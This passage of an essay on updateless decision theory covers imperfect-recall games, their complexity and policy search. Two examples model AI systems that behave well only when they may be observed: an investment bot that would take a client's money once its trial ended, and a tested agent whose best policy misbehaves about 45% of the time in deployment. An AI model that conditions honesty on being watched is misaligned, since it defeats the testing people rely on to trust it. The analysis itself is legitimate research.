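An equilibrium that is easy to find may still be worse than another policy. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium worth at least a given amount. The agent can find a policy that no self would change on its own, but it may have no practical way to learn how much better another policy would be.

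### Would more memory help?

Since perfect recall makes the best policy easy to find, a designer could give the agent a better memory. Berker and colleagues measure the benefit by dividing what a player gets with perfect recall by what she gets without it. The absentminded driver's best policy gives him 4/3 on average. With perfect recall he would always get home and receive 4, so his ratio is 3.

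They show that an agent that plays its best policy loses from forgetting only if it is absentminded or if chance events occur in the game. The Monday and Tuesday game has neither, so adding memory would not improve on its best policy. In general, computing this ratio or even approximating it is NP-hard. If the designer can add only a limited amount of memory, choosing what to add is also NP-hard, even for someone who can look up the best policy for every version of the game.

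Memory can also change how others treat the agent. In an example by Berker and colleagues, Alice gives an investment bot a free trial before trusting it with her money. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over has reason to behave well throughout, because if it cheated, it would probably be caught during the trial. A bot that remembers would behave well in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and declines to use the bot, which leaves both worse off.

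An agent that forgets only its own actions can work out its best plan as if it remembered them. In the Monday and Tuesday game, this plan is to go right on Monday and repeat Monday's choice on Tuesday. Because the plan has no randomness, the agent can infer on Tuesday that it went right. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting *A-loss recall*. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) gives two methods for converting games without absentmindedness into games with A-loss recall, and shows how to find the smallest conversion. Because the original problem is NP-hard, some conversions must be very large or very slow to find, unless P = NP.

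### When nobody can write out the tree

A short description can define an enormous tree. With two possible signals at each of fifty steps, there are 2^50 possible series of signals, more than a quadrillion. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) measure the difficulty of a problem relative to the size of such a description. Their problem involves a team with a shared reward, whose members each see only their own observations. The input is a table of the states, the probabilities of moving between them, what each member sees, and the rewards. The number of steps must be smaller than the number of states.

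With two or more members, deciding whether any joint policy reaches a target is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, while most researchers believe, but haven't proven, the same of NP-complete problems. This is consistent with the NP result for written-out trees, because the tree can be exponentially larger than the table.

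The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, with rules for which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each player. Each player then names a tile. They lose 1 if the two answers break a rule, or if they name different tiles for the same square. They can be certain of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid plan for the whole floor. On a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, one play takes about 40 steps, but the plan must cover more than a million squares. A player who sees a different square is in effect a different self, whose choice must fit the choices made for neighbouring squares.

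For a single agent that sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with polynomial memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state, a single set of probabilities from which the whole team can plan. If the members share all their observations, the jump does not occur.

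However, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) finds that adding communication doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of any class of team problem it studies. The two findings are compatible if sharing everything with no loss of utility is a special case. When sending messages lowers the team's utility, or messages are limited, the team also has to work out what to send. The paper also identifies easier classes. Some can be solved in polynomial time, such as certain problems in which the members work towards set goals and don't affect one another's progress or observations.

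### Climbing instead of comparing

An agent that can't compare all its policies can try to improve the one it has:

1. Estimate its current policy in every situation.
2. Work out how U would change if it took each available action slightly more often in its present situation.
3. Shift towards the action with the greatest gain.
4. Update the estimate of its policy and repeat.

With ten steps, this requires 2,046 slopes per round, one for each of the two actions in each of 1,023 situations. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* notes that computing all the slopes takes time proportional to the size of the tree, if the full tree is available. Each self behaves much as in UDT 1.0, since it judges by U but changes only its own action.

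The *Surprise Game* shows how the method works when something predicts the agent. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights, so

U(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

Never fighting is worth 0.5 and always fighting is worth 0. The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which is worth 0.5625. If p is the probability of fighting and U is the expected payoff, the slope of U is 0.5 − 2p. An agent that starts at p = 0 and repeatedly adds a tenth of the slope to p moves to 0.05, then 0.09, then 0.122. After ten steps p is about 0.223, and U is within 0.001 of its maximum. Because U is concave, the agent can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best policy.

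A cruder version always takes the action that the slope favours. The agent fights if it thinks its probability of fighting is below 1/4, and otherwise plays safe. Suppose its estimate of this probability starts at 0 and is then the fraction of past rounds in which it fought. It fights in rounds 1, 6, 10, 14 and so on, and that fraction approaches 1/4.

This works only if the monster can't predict individual rounds. A monster that knows the rule will be prepared in exactly the rounds when the agent fights. The agent then averages 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is less than it would get by never fighting. Real randomization avoids this problem as long as the monster can't foresee its results.

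### Does climbing work better with many situations?

In other games, climbing can get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest. Defenders of the method argue that this should be rare when there are many situations, because a search stops only where every direction leads down, and that seems less likely the more directions there are. If each of ten directions were equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the others, all ten would lead down less than 0.1% of the time.

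This argument is about typical cases and is not a proof. We can test it by giving every policy an independent random payoff between 0 and 1. With n situations and two actions in each, a policy has n neighbours that differ from it in one action. The probability that it is a peak, meaning that it beats all of them, is 1/(n + 1). With ten situations, about 93 of the 1,024 policies are peaks, so a search that changes one action at a time has many traps. But each peak is the highest of 11 random numbers, so its average payoff is 11/12, or about 0.92. With 1,023 situations, there are about 2^1,013 peaks, with an average payoff of 0.999. Adding situations therefore creates more traps but reduces how much payoff is lost, on average, by ending up in one.

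When the selves have to match one another, adding situations makes the best policy harder to reach. In the earlier game, where "all right" has a utility of 2 and "all left" has a utility of 1, selves that start with the same probability of going right reach "all right" only if that probability is above a threshold, which is 1/3 for two selves and 48.1% for ten. If the shared starting probability is random, they reach "all right" 67% of the time with two selves and 52% with ten.

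*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tests several local search methods against Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes. Gurobi finished on only 28% of 61 test problems. In the finished cases that the paper reports in detail, the local methods reached the same value, often in under a second, while Gurobi took one to four minutes.

The local methods did less well on games with random payoffs. In one such game, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while typical runs of the local methods reached between 0.55 and 0.65. On two large problems of another type, the local methods found better policies than Gurobi, which had not finished its search. The paper also constructs a game in which all the local methods tested end up arbitrarily far below the best policy.

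Random starting points can hide traps from such tests. In one of the paper's examples, a tester tries out an agent before deploying it. The tester runs one test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves well, a second with probability 4/5. The agent can't tell a test from deployment. Misbehaving in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0, while in deployment misbehaving pays 10 and behaving well pays 1. If the agent behaves well with probability g, its expected utility is

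U(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The best policy, at g ≈ 0.55, is worth about 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, but it is a local optimum because behaving well slightly more often lowers U. A search gets stuck there only if it starts with g below about 0.02. The paper reports the median of twelve runs from random starts, which would almost certainly not show this failure.

### What the early agent doesn't know

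An agent needs to know U before it can compare policies or improve one step by step. An updateless agent's starting probabilities must include everything it needs to know about how the environment responds to its policy. If those probabilities came from a hasty guess, the mistake can bind all its later selves.

Suppose an agent can earn 1 a day for 100 days. At the start, it thinks there is a 1% chance that a perfect predictor will pay it 20,000 on the first morning if it would refuse to work in every situation. Refusing is then worth 0.01 × 20,000 = 200, compared with 100 for working, so it chooses to refuse. When no payment arrives, the agent can be sure that there is no predictor, but it still refuses to work for all 100 days because its policy covers this situation too.

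If the 1% was well founded, this is the same kind of loss as paying Omega after tails. But a few more minutes of thought might have lowered the 1% to 0.01%. Refusing would then have been worth only 2, and the agent gives up 100 because it chose too soon.

### How far an early commitment can reach

*Influence measures* help identify where such commitments matter. The influence of a situation on an observation is how much the observation's chance changes when the agent switches its action in that situation, so an influence of 0.03 means a change of three percentage points. These measures are simplest to apply when the chance of each next observation is a constant plus a sum of terms, one for each situation, that depend only on the agent's action there. Describing such an environment with ten steps and two signals takes about a million numbers, instead of more than 2^1,023.

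One can judge whether an early commitment should govern a situation by comparing the situation's starting probability with its influence on the first observation. If the probability is much larger, the agent's action matters mainly for what happens afterward, whereas if the influence is much larger, the action matters mainly because of how the environment responded at the start.

The comparison is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores how much is at stake. In the earlier loan example, the applicant gains 100 from a loan and loses 60 by repaying it. Suppose he gets the loan with probability 0.2 if he would never repay and 0.2 + m if he would certainly repay, so that the influence of his action on the day of repayment is m. If he currently never repays, a small increase in his probability of repaying gains him 100 × m per unit of that probability through the lender's decision, and loses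 him 60 × 0.2 = 12 per unit through repayments. He should therefore move towards repaying if m is above 0.12, whereas comparing m with the probability of getting the loan would put the threshold at 0.2.

In environments of this kind, the total influence on the first observation can't exceed 1. If it did, the agent could change that observation's probability by more than 100 percentage points by switching from actions that all lower it to actions that all raise it. The example with the predictor that required refusal in every situation isn't an environment of this kind, because the predictor responds to the combination of all the agent's actions.

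The limit also restricts how often the start can take priority. The situations whose influence on the start exceeds their probability have influences that add up to at most 1, so their probabilities add up to less than 1. That sum is the expected number of times the agent will be in such a situation, so on average this happens less than once, however long the agent acts. It can still happen often in a history that seemed very unlikely at the start.

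A stronger condition would rule that out. Let h1, h2, ... be the successive situations in some infinite history, P(hi) their starting probabilities, and m(hi) their influences on some fixed early observation. The agent outgrows its early commitments if

(m(h1)/P(h1) + ... + m(hn)/P(hn)) / n → 0 as n grows,

for every history and every early observation. For example, if the observations are fair coin tosses, each particular series of i results has probability 1/2^i. If its influence on the start is 1/4^i, the ratio is 1/2^i, which is below 0.1% after ten tosses. If the influence only halves with each toss, the ratio never shrinks, and the early commitment keeps its hold.

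This condition is a proposed goal, and no known decision procedure has been proved to meet it in general. It also doesn't limit the losses the agent may suffer before the influence fades. The payoff can be complicated even when the effects on observations are simple. In the Surprise Game, for example, the chance that the monster is prepared is p, but U contains p².

### Can the policy wait for better information?

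An updateless agent can still learn, because a policy may assign different actions to different observations. For example, the agent can choose the policy "study the problem for a month, then do whatever the evidence favours". As *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* puts it, deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later. In UDT 2, a further version of the theory, the agent represents policies as programs and also decides how long to think before choosing one.

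This helps only if the early agent knows how little it knows. Suppose it thinks that more thought would improve its policy by only 0.5 and that waiting would lose 1. It will then choose at once, even if waiting would have gained 8. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that *logical induction*, a leading method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of its early estimates.

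Waiting can also put an agent at a disadvantage when other agents are choosing policies. If two drivers are heading towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, the one who visibly commits first to driving straight gains an advantage. Two updateless agents may therefore race to commit before they have thought much, and crash because both committed. The race also leaves them less time to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing one action.

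The reply that a policy can respond to later learning works best for observations, such as the result of a coin toss, and it's much less clear how it applies to mathematics. Suppose Omega replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the millionth digit of π, and asks for $10 if the digit is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, which makes paying worth $45. An agent that has calculated it and found it even knows that it could never have been odd, so paying loses $10.

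To be updateless about this, the agent would have to choose its policy using the probabilities it had before the calculation. But any agent that can choose a policy has already done some calculating, and nothing marks a particular point in that process as the start. If the agent uses probabilities from too early, it relies on very poor estimates, but if it thinks for longer first, it updates on what it works out, which the theory was meant to avoid.

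Demski, who wrote *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, still thinks it is worth being updateless about ordinary observations but not about mathematics. He is uncomfortable with this distinction because he doubts there is a clean line between the two. He suggests that agents might instead learn to be updateless. They would aim for good results in the problems that UDT handles well, but would not rely on one fixed set of starting probabilities.
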